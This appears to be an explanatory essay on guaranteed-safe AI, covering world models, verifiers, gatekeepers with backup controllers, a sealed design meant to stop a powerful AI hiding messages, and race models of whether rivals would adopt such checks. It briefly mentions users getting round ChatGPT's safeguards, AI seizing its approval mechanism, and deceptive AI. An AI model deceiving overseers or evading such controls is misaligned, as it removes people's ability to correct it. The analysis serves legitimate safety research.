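# Guaranteed-safe AI: does it assume that alignment is hard and that the world can coordinate?

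## What guaranteed-safe AI is and which two assumptions are in dispute

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling powerful AI by mathematical proof. A developer would deploy a system only after establishing, with a machine-checkable argument, that the chance of certain defined harms stays below an agreed limit. Aircraft, nuclear power stations and medical devices already have to pass rigorous safety certification, but AI developers mostly rely on tests. They try a model on many inputs, ask skilled users to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming), and release the model if nothing alarming turns up. Such tests can find faults but cannot show that none remain. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for several months before release. Users got round its safeguards within a day.

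Some critics doubt that anyone could write such proofs about a world as complicated as ours. Another criticism is that, even if the proofs existed, they would help only if ordinary methods of making AI safe fail and rival companies and governments still cooperate well enough to all accept the checks, which would be an odd combination to plan for.

The proposals build on proof-carrying code, an older technique introduced in George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program arrives with a proof that it obeys certain rules. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, wanted to extend this to the whole infrastructure around advanced AI, including chips that would run only programs with a proof of compliance. In early 2024 ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, took up the idea in Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme under David Dalrymple. The programme has since turned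 towards strengthening society's defences because timely international consensus on the original scheme has become less likely, according to Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). In May 2024 a paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen others, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gave this family of proposals its name and definition. They credit the Bletchley summit, where four of them noticed how similar their separate plans were.

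### The three parts

Under the definition of Dalrymple and colleagues, a guaranteed-safe system is one that carries a quantitative safety guarantee, and three components produce the guarantee.

The world model is a mathematical description of the AI's environment that predicts the effects of a given action. It has to represent both uncertainty that people can express as probabilities and what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where people can list the possibilities but have no basis for assigning them probabilities. The definition requires the model to cover every future effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, to err on the side of allowing too many possible outcomes.

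The safety specification is a formal statement of what must not happen, often an upper limit on the probability of harm. It should express the risks society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation.

The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model. Its output may be a full proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on the true value with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1 and a sound bound is level 9, and they hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

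The system is written as (π, m, ψ, V). The policy π maps past observations and actions to the next action, m is the world model, and ψ(π, m) scores the policy in that model from 0 to 1. V is the algorithm that computes or estimates the score. The system qualifies as guaranteed safe if V's output falls within a permitted range.

An electricity grid makes a convenient example. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, lists grid balancing among the early applications, and in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI* he put the cost of balancing at about £3bn a year, up from about half a billion ten years earlier. Suppose an AI controller decides every five minutes when to charge and discharge the grid's batteries. The world model would contain equations for demand, for wind and solar output, for the limits of each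 transmission line and for how often power stations fail. For the specification one can borrow the formula that Dalrymple gives as an illustration:

P(someone comes to harm with the AI acting, and the same person would not have if the AI did nothing) < 1/10,000

The formula counts harm against the controller only if someone is worse off than they would have been had it done nothing. A blackout that a storm would have caused anyway does not count, but a patient's ventilator stopping because the controller drained a battery at the wrong moment does. A controller that never acted would satisfy the formula perfectly, so satisfying it does not show that a system is useful. Dalrymple therefore wants a separate specification of success at the task, and a demonstration that improves on existing operations.

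Proving the bound takes the most work, and the proposal is to have AI do it. This is acceptable because of the proof certificate, which is data that lets a small, trusted program check a claim, so nobody has to trust whoever produced it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication, and the check is just as good if a liar supplied the numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check formal proofs, so people need to understand the checker and the theorem but not the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro draw the consequence that matters most for the dispute, which is that a proof's validity doesn't depend on the goals of the AI that wrote it.

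### The gatekeeper and the backup controller

Nobody could check in advance everything that a large neural network might do in every condition of the grid, because the number of conditions grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dalrymple's design therefore puts a gatekeeper, a checking layer, between the AI and the world. (He also uses the word for the whole workflow that produces a verified system.) At each time step it works like this:

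1. The main controller, a neural network whose insides may remain a mystery, proposes an action, such as running the batteries down to 10% to cover the evening peak.
2. Before the action takes effect, the gatekeeper computes from the world model how likely the action is to leave the grid in a state from which a backup controller could not restore safety. A state from which the backup very probably can restore it is called recoverable.
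3. If the risk of leaving the recoverable states is low enough, the action goes ahead and the cycle starts again.
4. If the risk is too high, or the computation runs out of time, the gatekeeper blocks the action and the backup controller takes over.

The backup is a much smaller network whose only job is to keep the grid within safe limits. It would probably run the grid expensively. But the check at the previous step has already shown that the backup can recover from the present state, so the switch never comes too late, at least in the model. The argument works like mathematical induction, since the grid starts in a recoverable state and each permitted step leads, with high probability, to another one. Engineers can therefore prove before deployment, without knowing what the main controller will propose, that the checks will keep the system safe. They also need the backup because switching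 the AI off may be dangerous, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car in motion.

Keeping a system safe "with high probability" can require a very low risk at each step. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day, so keeping its total risk for one day under 1 in 10,000 requires an average risk per step of less than about 1 in 2.9 million.

The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. If the equations leave out a way for the grid to fail, the grid can fail even though the proof is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and the 288 steps of the example, errors in the model alone could cause failure with a probability of nearly 3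 in 10,000, which is already above the limit. They recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the model no longer matches reality. They also argue that every safety method rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is fair, but writing an assumption down does not make it more accurate, and human experts still have to audit the model and the specification.

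In Dalrymple's fuller account, the most powerful AI never interacts with the grid. It runs inside a sealed computing environment, where it designs the special-purpose controller. It can output only a solution with a proof that the solution is correct and unique, which prevents it from hiding a message in its choice among several solutions. He intends this arrangement for what he calls the critical period, when AI is too dangerous to release freely but people can still contain it. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he said the whole stack was mostly theoretical and that about 57 mathematicians were working on its foundations.

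### Alignment difficulty, races and two games

Alignment difficulty means how hard it is to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Ordinary training and testing achieve this at modest cost if alignment is easy, but leave faults that may appear only after release if it is hard. Dalrymple and colleagues give several reasons to expect alignment to be hard. For example, people find it difficult to state a goal exactly as they mean it, and a system trained on human approval may learn to take control of the approval mechanism instead of doing what people want.

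Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to cut safety work for fear that another will build advanced AI first. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that they saw little sign that regulation would withstand this pressure. Whether rivals can escape it depends on what each gains and loses, and two standard games from game theory describe the different cases.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. For example, two petrol stations across the road from each other each have reason to cut prices, either to take the other's customers or to avoid losing their own. Both end up with thin margins. A promise to keep prices high would not help, because each station would profit most by breaking it while the other kept it.

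In a stag hunt, each side does best to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. Suppose two neighbours agree to move a piano on Saturday morning. If both turn up, they move the piano, which is the best outcome for both. If only one turns up, he wastes his morning and would have done better to stay home. Neither has any reason to stay home if he is sure the other will come, but either might if he doubts it.

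A checkable guarantee helps more in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, proof that the other side is cooperating is enough to make cooperation the better choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side can still gain by exploiting the other's cooperation, so the agreement also needs penalties. Dalrymple's thesis includes a small model in which the choice between safe AI and ungated AI can be either game, depending on the numbers. Ungated AI, which he labels "mainstream", is powerful AI deployed without the check.

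### The charge

Stated precisely, the charge joins three claims, and a person can accept any one of them without the others.

*The approach is needed only if alignment is hard.* If ordinary methods already produce AI that does what its developers intend, proofs add little besides expense and delay. Supporters partly encourage this reading, since Dalrymple and colleagues argue from the failure of existing methods that the problem is "fundamentally hard, on a technical level". But some of their arguments don't depend on alignment being hard. Operators of a power grid want assurance against accidents and intruders even if the system is aligned. Tegmark and Omohundro also distinguish a world that merely turns out to be safe from one in which people have very good grounds for confidence that it is. People lack those grounds if they can't tell an aligned AI from a deceptive one. The claim is therefore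 more plausible if "hard" includes situations in which nobody can tell how hard alignment is.

*The approach works only if all capable developers adopt it.* A capable developer is any company, state or group able to build AI that could cause a catastrophe. The blogger dynomight illustrates the worry in *The second system problem* with a short story in which one person builds a harmless AI and a careless imitator then builds another that kills everyone. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that technical solutions are not enough unless the world implements them, and Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global standard for hardware. Whether the assumption holds depends on what "works" means. If a rival laboratory skips its checks, the grid controller is no less safe, but the grid's customers are not protected from the rival's system, unless verified infrastructure can supply some of that protection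 too.

*Hard alignment itself makes universal adoption unlikely.* The harder it is to make AI safe, the longer the safe route takes and the more a developer gains by leaving it. Each developer then has more reason to suspect that others are doing the same. But the same difficulty also makes a developer who skips the checks more likely to lose control of its own system, and developers have little reason to race for a system that would probably destroy them. Which effect is larger is an open question, and the charge holds only if the first is larger.

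The chance that both conditions hold depends on how they are linked, as well as on how likely each one is. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that alignment has a 50% chance of being hard and universal adoption has a 25% chance overall. If the two are independent, both hold in 12.5% of cases. If adoption instead has a 40% chance when alignment is easy and a 10% chance when it is hard, its overall chance is still 25%, but the chance of both falls to 5%. If those two figures are swapped, the chance of both rises to 20%. The same estimates for each condition therefore allow a fourfold difference in how often the approach would have the circumstances it is supposed to need.

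The difficulty of alignment and the world's ability to coordinate are both matters of degree, and governments have to decide what to fund before they know either. As a first simplification, though, each assumption can be treated as true or false, which gives four cases, each with its own question.

| | Universal adoption is reachable | Universal adoption is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment is hard** | If rivals can agree to run only verified systems, why would they not agree to stop building dangerous ones altogether? | Can verified software and infrastructure protect people from an ungated system that someone else releases? |
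| **Alignment is easy** | What does a proof add to ordinary training and testing, and is it worth the delay? | Would anyone pay for guarantees for their own commercial or security reasons, and how much harm follows if others do not? |

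## The view that a gatekeeper protects only if every capable developer uses one

A safety guarantee covers one AI system in one setting, but one dangerous system anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose five developers can each build an AI able to cause a disaster that nobody could contain, and four of them put theirs behind a gatekeeper. The fifth AI can still cause the disaster, however good the guarantees on the other four are.

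dynomight's story about the careless imitator illustrates this view. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, calls the difficulty of "getting all relevant developers to adopt safe enough practices" the "adoption problem". The post is about safety practices in general, and it grants that competition can improve them. Customers get upset when a model is unreliable, and once one company finds a fix, its rivals have to find one too. But this pressure applies to faults that customers notice, and it has little effect on a developer that has no such customers or can do without them.

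Developers also have a reason not to use a gatekeeper. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the fast.ai website, argues that a full AI model is "vastly more powerful than any 'ensured safe' service based on it". The essay opposes proposals to regulate frontier AI on the grounds that they would leave the raw models, and the power that goes with them, in the hands of a few established companies. Its point about full models applies even more strongly to Dalrymple's design, in which the most powerful AI may output only solutions with proofs attached. Such an AI is much more useful than the outputs its gatekeeper allows, and a rival who builds one without a gatekeeper can use all its abilities.

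Developers reckless enough to do this may also be competent enough to matter. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that "corner-cutting is often competitive". Its examples are Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose managers played down a flaw in the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies were, and still are, among the largest in their industries. Two examples can't show how often recklessness and competence go together, but they do show that nobody should count on reckless developers falling behind.

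### Five developers and their gates

As an illustration, suppose that five developers each deploy a powerful system, that each ungated system has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. The chance that none causes a catastrophe is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the overall risk is about 41%. Suppose also that a gatekeeper cuts one system's risk to 0.6% (it can't reach zero, because the world model may be wrong). The middle column below gives the overall risk as more developers adopt gatekeepers. The right-hand column does the same for a world where alignment is so hard that an ungated system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe.

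| Developers using a gatekeeper | Overall risk if an ungated system has a 10% risk | Overall risk if an ungated system has a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 97% |
| One | 35% | 94% |
| Two | 28% | 88% |
| Three | 20% | 75% |
| Four | 12% | 51% |
| All five | 3% | 3% |

In the 10% world, each gate removes between 6 and 9 percentage points of risk. The last gate removes the most, but only about a quarter of the total reduction. The first gate cuts the remaining risk by about a seventh, while the last cuts it by three quarters. In the 50% world, the last gate provides half of the total reduction, and the first provides 3 of the 94 percentage points. The overall chance of a good outcome is the product of each system's chance, so gating a system that would have failed half the time nearly doubles the overall chance. The first gates add little because the ungated systems keep that chance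 very small.

So the claim that early adopters achieve almost nothing is right if alignment is hard and exaggerated if the risks are modest. A catastrophe would harm the developers too, so the table also shows how much safety each one gains for itself. In the 50% world, a developer that went first would accept months of delay to lower its own risk of catastrophe by 3 points. If the other four had already adopted gatekeepers, the same delay would lower it by 48 points. Because each developer benefits much more from adopting when the others do too, the choice may be a stag hunt, a possibility Dalrymple explores in a model for ARIA.

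Independence is a strong assumption, because the five developers may all rely on similar training methods, and a flaw in those methods could then affect every system at once. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 10% chance that the common method is flawed in a way that makes any ungated system catastrophic. The overall risk is then 10% with no gates and still about 10% when four of the five developers have one. It falls substantially only when the fifth does too.

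The result is very different if only the first powerful system matters, because it either causes the disaster or puts its owner in a position to prevent one. If each of the five developers is equally likely to come first, the overall risk is 10% without gates, and each gate lowers it by just under 2 percentage points, whoever adopts it. If everybody knows who will come first, a gate on that developer alone lowers the risk to 0.6%. This looks like the best case for the approach, but a gate takes time to build, and the front-runner may lose its lead while building it.

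### Racing when safety is slow

If alignment is hard, verification could add years to a project instead of weeks, and skipping it could then decide the race.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure mathematically, as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

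Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the answer depends on Δ, the leader's margin in capability over the team in second place:

leader's safety level = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

To see why, suppose the leader takes every precaution. That lowers its score by one point, so a team that is Δ behind can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below 1 − Δ. Overtaking is then worth at most 1 − Δ to that team, while letting the leader win safely is worth 1 − e. If Δ is at least e, overtaking isn't worth the risk, and the leader can keep every precaution. With a smaller lead, it has to drop precautions until the team behind no longer wants to overtake.

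In this case, more teams and more enmity both raise the risk of disaster. With µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the formulas give a 67% risk for two teams and 83% for five. Halving the enmity lowers these to 42% and 67%. The race is safest when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, because nobody can then tell whether cutting a corner would help. Adding teams can lower the risk in one case, when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

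The percentages themselves mean little, because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and so already assumes that alignment is hard. But it can still show how the risk changes if alignment is harder. If full precautions set a team back twice as much, relative to the differences in capability between teams, the effect is the same as halving µ. With five teams at full enmity who know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 67% at µ = 2 to 83% at µ = 1 and 92% at µ = 0.5. Near µ = 0, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions.

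The model partly answers the objection that developers have little reason to race towards their own destruction. A team that causes a disaster gets nothing, but teams still cut corners because they also lose something if a rival wins, and a little less safety makes that less likely. The objection holds at e = 0, where every team takes full precautions. How far it holds for real companies and states depends on how much they would mind losing and whether they believe in the danger. Every team in the model knows its exact chance of causing a disaster, so a developer that thinks alignment is easy when it is hard would cut more corners than the model predicts.

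*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about how people behave in a race. Participants, 338 of whom are in the main analysis, played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The set-up resembles the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where safe developers pay a cost, unsafe ones move faster, and the risk of a setback falls only on whoever takes it. In the experiment, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

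Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that a higher ceiling would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. Participants' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. Exploratory analysis suggested that the state of the race mattered more. Players chose the unsafe option more often after their rival had done so, and they tended to choose it more when they were behind. These patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment, because the researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed. A game with small stakes also differs greatly from a decision about a national AI programme. Within those limits, the result gives little support to the expectation that greater danger will produce restraint by itself, and it suggests that one developer skipping its gate could lead others to skip theirs.

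In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the loser never deploys anything, which leaves out this view's main concern. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption. Two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and each again trades safety against performance, but the better performer is no longer certain to win. Its chance of winning depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. When m is low, luck plays a large part. As m grows without limit, the smallest edge in performance decides the winner, and the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

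More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety then adds more to the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results. As the uncertainty shrank, the United States put far more into speed than into safety. The case fits their model well, but it isn't much of a test because they chose it as an illustration. They also find that knowing a rival's capability makes a race more dangerous only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races it reduces the danger, since a state that can see it is far behind may stop trying.

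Emery-Xu and colleagues then let the loser's safety count as well. Overall safety becomes a weighted average of the two states' safety, with a weight γ on the winner that runs from 1, where only the winner matters, down to 0.5, where both matter equally. As γ falls, both states invest less in safety. The paper calls this a public-good effect. Each state's precautions slow only that state, but if it wins, part of its safety depends on what the other side did. In the formula for the case where neither state knows its capability, at an enmity of 0.9, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the safety level to 55% of what it was, provided neither level is at its maximum.

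This is the most direct theoretical support for the view because it connects both parts of the complaint. When an ungated rival can harm everyone, universal adoption matters more, but each developer has less reason to adopt a gatekeeper. An average is still a weaker assumption than the one behind the table of five developers, where one failure ruins the result whatever the others do.

### How many developers have to agree

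The more developers there are who could cause a catastrophe, the harder it is to ensure that all of them use a gatekeeper, and nobody has an exact count. As a rough guide, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 companies published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025, a document describing how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. This count may include companies that aren't at the frontier, and it omits state projects and companies that publish nothing. The report adds that most such risk management is voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of it law.

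If there are twelve developers instead of five, and each ungated system still carries a 10% risk, the overall risk without gates is 72%. Gating eleven of them reduces it to 16%, and gating all twelve reduces it to 7%. That is still more than twice the risk with five gated developers, so a larger field needs better gates as well as more of them.

Open-weight models make the number of capable developers harder to pin down. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download a model and run it without a gatekeeper. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lag the frontier by about four months. If that gap persisted once models became able to cause a catastrophe, every group with enough computing power to run a downloaded model would become a capable developer within about four months. Protection would then depend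 on whether verified infrastructure could withstand what those groups did.

The gap may not last. Developers could stop publishing weights as models become more dangerous, and the lag in a particular dangerous skill may differ from the lag in general ability. But close competitors matter even if nobody publishes anything. A developer only months ahead can lose its lead to a single rival release, and if it was the only one using a gatekeeper, the leading system would then have none.

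### What a lead or a small coalition would need

The approach may not require every developer to adopt it. If one careful developer, or a few acting together, got far enough ahead, they could finish a verified system before anyone else had a dangerous one. They could then use it to strengthen everyone's defences, or offer its benefits to other developers who agreed to the same checks.

In the race model, the leader can take every precaution if its lead is at least e, the enmity between teams. A lead of 1 equals the progress a team gives up by taking full precautions. The lead has to make up for all of that progress if a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, and for half of it if the enmity is half as great. Such leads are rare when there are many competitors. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance that one team is far enough ahead is 25% with two teams and 3% with five.

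A coalition improves these odds. If the top teams stop racing one another, the lead that matters is the gap between the best of them and the best outsider. On the same assumptions, the top two of five teams would have a large enough lead in 19% of cases, and the top three in 50%. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. A coalition of three is also easier to imagine than an agreement among a dozen companies and several governments.

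AI Impacts, a research group, argues on its blog that such an agreement should be within reach. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all run leading AI companies and describe AI as a huge and imminent risk. AI Impacts doubts that a mutual pause would fail to happen if they decided together that they wanted one. It recognises that China's leader would also have to agree, but doubts that this is as impossible as people assume. The same argument applies to a shared rule on gatekeepers, which would restrict the companies less because they could keep building. AI Impacts rightly asks for a specific obstacle instead of accepting "race dynamics" as an explanation. That obstacle is probably the developers who don't join. Four companies that slow down give up part of their lead over everyone else, and in the table of five developers, a coalition of three still leaves a 20% risk if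 the other two continue without gatekeepers.

A modest lead over a hostile competitor could also be worse than a tie. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe find that a laggard with little capability doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A capable laggard facing a bitter rival cuts corners instead, and the shared risk then falls if it catches up. For a lead to be safer than a tie, the leader would need to be so far ahead that the competitor gave up, and trying to get there is also dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a state which sees a rival approaching superintelligence may treat this as a threat to its existence and use military force, and that hurrying makes the leader more likely to lose control of its own system.

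A coalition that can't outrun other developers may still be able to bargain with them. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping it. But when the rewards of being first are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow. A coalition with a gatekeeper might offer its verified systems on the same terms, using its lead to get others to adopt the checks.

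The coalition's lead must cover the extra time it takes to verify its system. It must then last until outsiders have accepted gatekeepers or the world's defences can withstand an ungated system, because developers who lose the race can still deploy what they have. If verification added a year and the second period took six months, the coalition would need to be 18 months ahead and to keep its models from being stolen throughout. Open-weight models are about four months behind, so the coalition would have to more than quadruple the present gap or bring in the developers who publish those models.

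## The view that safety guarantees can make cooperation the stable choice

According to the charge, rivals must agree to hold back before guaranteed-safe AI can be of any use. Dalrymple argues in his ARIA thesis that agreement could instead result from the research, which could start without it. He thinks rivals refuse to hold back today because the safe route looks far too slow and seems to earn far too little on the way. If researchers showed that the route was shorter and more profitable than people think, holding back could become each rival's best choice, as long as the others held back too.

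Dalrymple calls this his "most aspirational theory of change", and it depends on scientists around the world coming to accept four claims: that developers can get useful work out of frontier AI while running it only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees; that those systems could eventually defend humanity against rogue AIs well enough to make the risk acceptable; that this would take less than 15 years; and that the guaranteed systems would meanwhile earn more than 5% of what unconstrained AI would have earned. He claims that a new Nash equilibrium would then appear in which everyone keeps to the safe path. Rivals would need to promise restraint only until the defences are in place, after which they could release the full potential of superhuman AI.

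A chart in the thesis plots the length of the delay against the income earned during it. According to Dalrymple's accessible edition, people currently think the safe path would take about 30 years and earn 3% of unconstrained AI's value, which puts them in the chart's "deadlock" zone, where cooperation isn't desirable. After a successful programme, they would expect 13 years and 6%, just inside the zone where the game is a stag hunt. Dalrymple expects the reality to be better still, at 10 years and about 17% to 20% (the figure varies within the thesis). The game is a prisoner's dilemma in the zone between deadlock and the stag hunt. An arrow labelled "Opportunity" runs from the present perception to the later one, so the programme would affect rivals by changing what they believe.

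Ammann's revised thesis treats this consensus as less likely, but the original model is still the most precise statement of how guarantees could produce cooperation, and it is simple enough for readers to recompute.

### Ten assumptions

The model has two players, and each chooses once between a safe design and a "mainstream" one, meaning between gated and ungated AI. Neither sees the other's choice first. Dalrymple lists ten assumptions:

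1. Three yes-or-no facts describe every outcome: whether a player wins the race, whether the winning design is gated, and whether there is an accident.
2. An accident is less likely with a gated design.
3. A gated design delivers a fraction α of the value that an ungated one would have delivered. A player who loses to an ungated rival, and survives, keeps a fraction β of what the winner gets.
4. Gating costs money only for the first T years, while gated systems earn a fraction α0 of what ungated ones would have earned. By then the players have used gated systems to end the period of acute risk, and the restriction lifts.
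5. Gated designs benefit everybody, so a player who loses to a gated rival keeps at least 99% of what the winner gets.
6. If both players make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning.
7. A gated player very rarely beats an ungated one, but if it does, the world gets the gated design.
8. If both players gate, the world gets a gated design.
9. After an accident, nothing else matters, including who won.
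10. An accident is worth 0, and winning with an ungated AI that behaves well is worth 1.

For the fourth assumption he derives a formula for the value that survives the delay:

α = α0 × (1 − γ^T) + γ^T

γ is the yearly discount factor, which makes a pound next year worth a little less than a pound today. Dalrymple sets it from the US Federal Reserve's interest rate at the time, 5.33%, so γ = 1/1.0533. At that rate, the first ten years account for 40.5% of the present value of everything a player will ever get from AI, and the years afterwards account for 59.5%. A player who waits ten years keeps all of the 59.5% and 16.9% of the other 40.5%, which adds 6.8 points. So α is about 66%, and most of it comes from the years after the wait.

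Because the tenth assumption sets the value of each year of waiting to zero, the formula counts value lost to delay as if it had been lost to an accident. A decade of ordinary life with few benefits from AI therefore scores nearly as badly, year for year, as a catastrophe. An investor in an AI company may see the matter roughly this way, but a government would presumably care that its citizens were alive in the meantime. If each year of waiting were worth half as much as a year with unconstrained AI, α would be 80% instead of 66%. In this respect, the model makes cooperation look harder than it would be for players who value the world as it is.

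### The payoffs

Dalrymple then sets the remaining numbers. A gated design has a 0.6% chance of an accident, and an ungated one has a 50% chance. A gated player has a 5% chance of beating an ungated one, and a player who loses to an ungated rival gets 10% of the winner's value. This 10% corresponds to an enmity (e) of 0.9 in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a rival's success is worth 1 − e.

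These assumptions are enough to rebuild the four payoffs, each from the point of view of one player:

- Both gate: 0.994 × (0.5 × 0.663 + 0.5 × 0.657) = 0.66
- Only the rival gates: 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.657 = 0.51
- Neither gates: 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.28
- Only this player gates: 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.08

In the second line, for example, the player races against a gated rival. The player wins 95% of the time and then has a 50% chance of an accident. In the other 5% of cases, the gated rival wins and shares nearly everything. All four results match the thesis.

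| This player's payoff | Rival gates | Rival does not gate |
|---|---|---|
| **Gates** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Does not gate** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does better by making the same choice as its rival. If the rival gates, the payoff is 0.66 for gating and 0.51 for racing, and if the rival races, it is 0.08 for gating and 0.28 for racing. The game is therefore a stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which both players gate and another in which neither does, and both prefer the first.

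Small changes in payoffs can change which game the players are in. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Suppose building a bomb costs 1, and a state that has one when its enemy doesn't can take 2 from it. Each state then does better to build, whether or not the other does, so the decision to build is a prisoner's dilemma. Once both states have bombs and either could destroy the other, the decision to use them is a stag hunt, under a few assumptions. In Dalrymple's model, the risk that a player's own AI destroys everything has a similar effect, because it makes a one-sided victory much less attractive.

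### How dangerous ungated AI has to look

The 50% accident risk matters more to this result than any other number. Dalrymple calls it "minimally confident", and it represents ignorance rather than an estimate of how hard alignment is. His footnote measures the distance between two beliefs by how much is at stake if one is wrong, then picks the belief that can't be very far from any other. With only two outcomes, accident and no accident, that belief is always a 50% chance of an accident. This is a reasonable way to represent ignorance, but players who think they know something about the risk will use a different number.

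Dalrymple's last chart shows how the game changes as the risk from ungated AI rises. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when ungated AI is fairly safe, then a stag hunt, and finally what he calls "No Conflict" when ungated AI is very dangerous. The thesis doesn't state the thresholds between these games, but they can be calculated from his equations. With the 5.33% discount rate used for the payoffs above, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the ungated risk is below about 34% and a stag hunt between 34% and 93%. Above 93%, gating is best whatever the rival does. With the chart's 1% discount rate and slightly lower income, the stag hunt begins at about 9%.

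The 34% threshold has a simple explanation. A player who breaks away from a gated rival almost always wins, so it gets the whole prize if its own AI behaves, which happens with probability 1 − p, where p is the ungated accident risk. A player who stays gets a smaller prize with very little risk. To a close approximation, then, staying is better if

α × (1 − g) > 1 − p

where g is the accident risk of a gated design. With the thesis's figures, the left side is 0.66, so p has to be above roughly 0.34.

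The same equations show how sure a player must be that its rival will gate, and the longest delay the players would accept. The results in this table also follow from Dalrymple's model but do not appear in his thesis. The middle columns assume the ten-year delay, and the last column keeps income during the delay at 16.9%.

| Ungated accident risk | How sure a player must be of one rival | How sure of each of four rivals | Longest delay at which cooperation can hold |
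|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No degree of certainty is enough | No degree of certainty is enough | 5 years |
| 40% | 82% | 95% | 12 years |
| 50% | 57% | 87% | 17 years |
| 60% | 38% | 78% | 24 years |
| 70% | 23% | 70% | 35 years |

In this model, hard alignment makes universal adoption more likely, contrary to the third claim in the charge. A developer who thinks ungated AI has a 70% chance of ending in catastrophe can cooperate with far less trust in its rivals than one who puts the risk at 40%. Hard alignment and cooperation would then tend to occur together, so a plan that needs both would be less odd than it looks.

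The charge can still be defended, because harder alignment may also mean a longer delay. But the last column shows that raising the risk from 50% to 70% raises the tolerable delay from 17 years to 35, so the charge holds only if the extra difficulty more than doubles the time the safe route takes. Nobody knows whether it would. The table does show that both effects can be measured in years, and that greater danger greatly increases the willingness to wait.

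Whether the players cooperate depends on how dangerous they believe ungated AI to be. If everyone thinks alignment is easy, they will race even if it is hard. They may also cooperate for years without needing to if they all think alignment is hard when it is actually easy.

### The assurance dilemma

Turning a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt adds a good equilibrium but doesn't remove the bad one. If each player expects the other to race, each gets 0.28 by racing and would get 0.08 by gating alone, so neither gates first. A programme could therefore meet all its goals and convince everybody that the safe path takes ten years without changing what anybody does.

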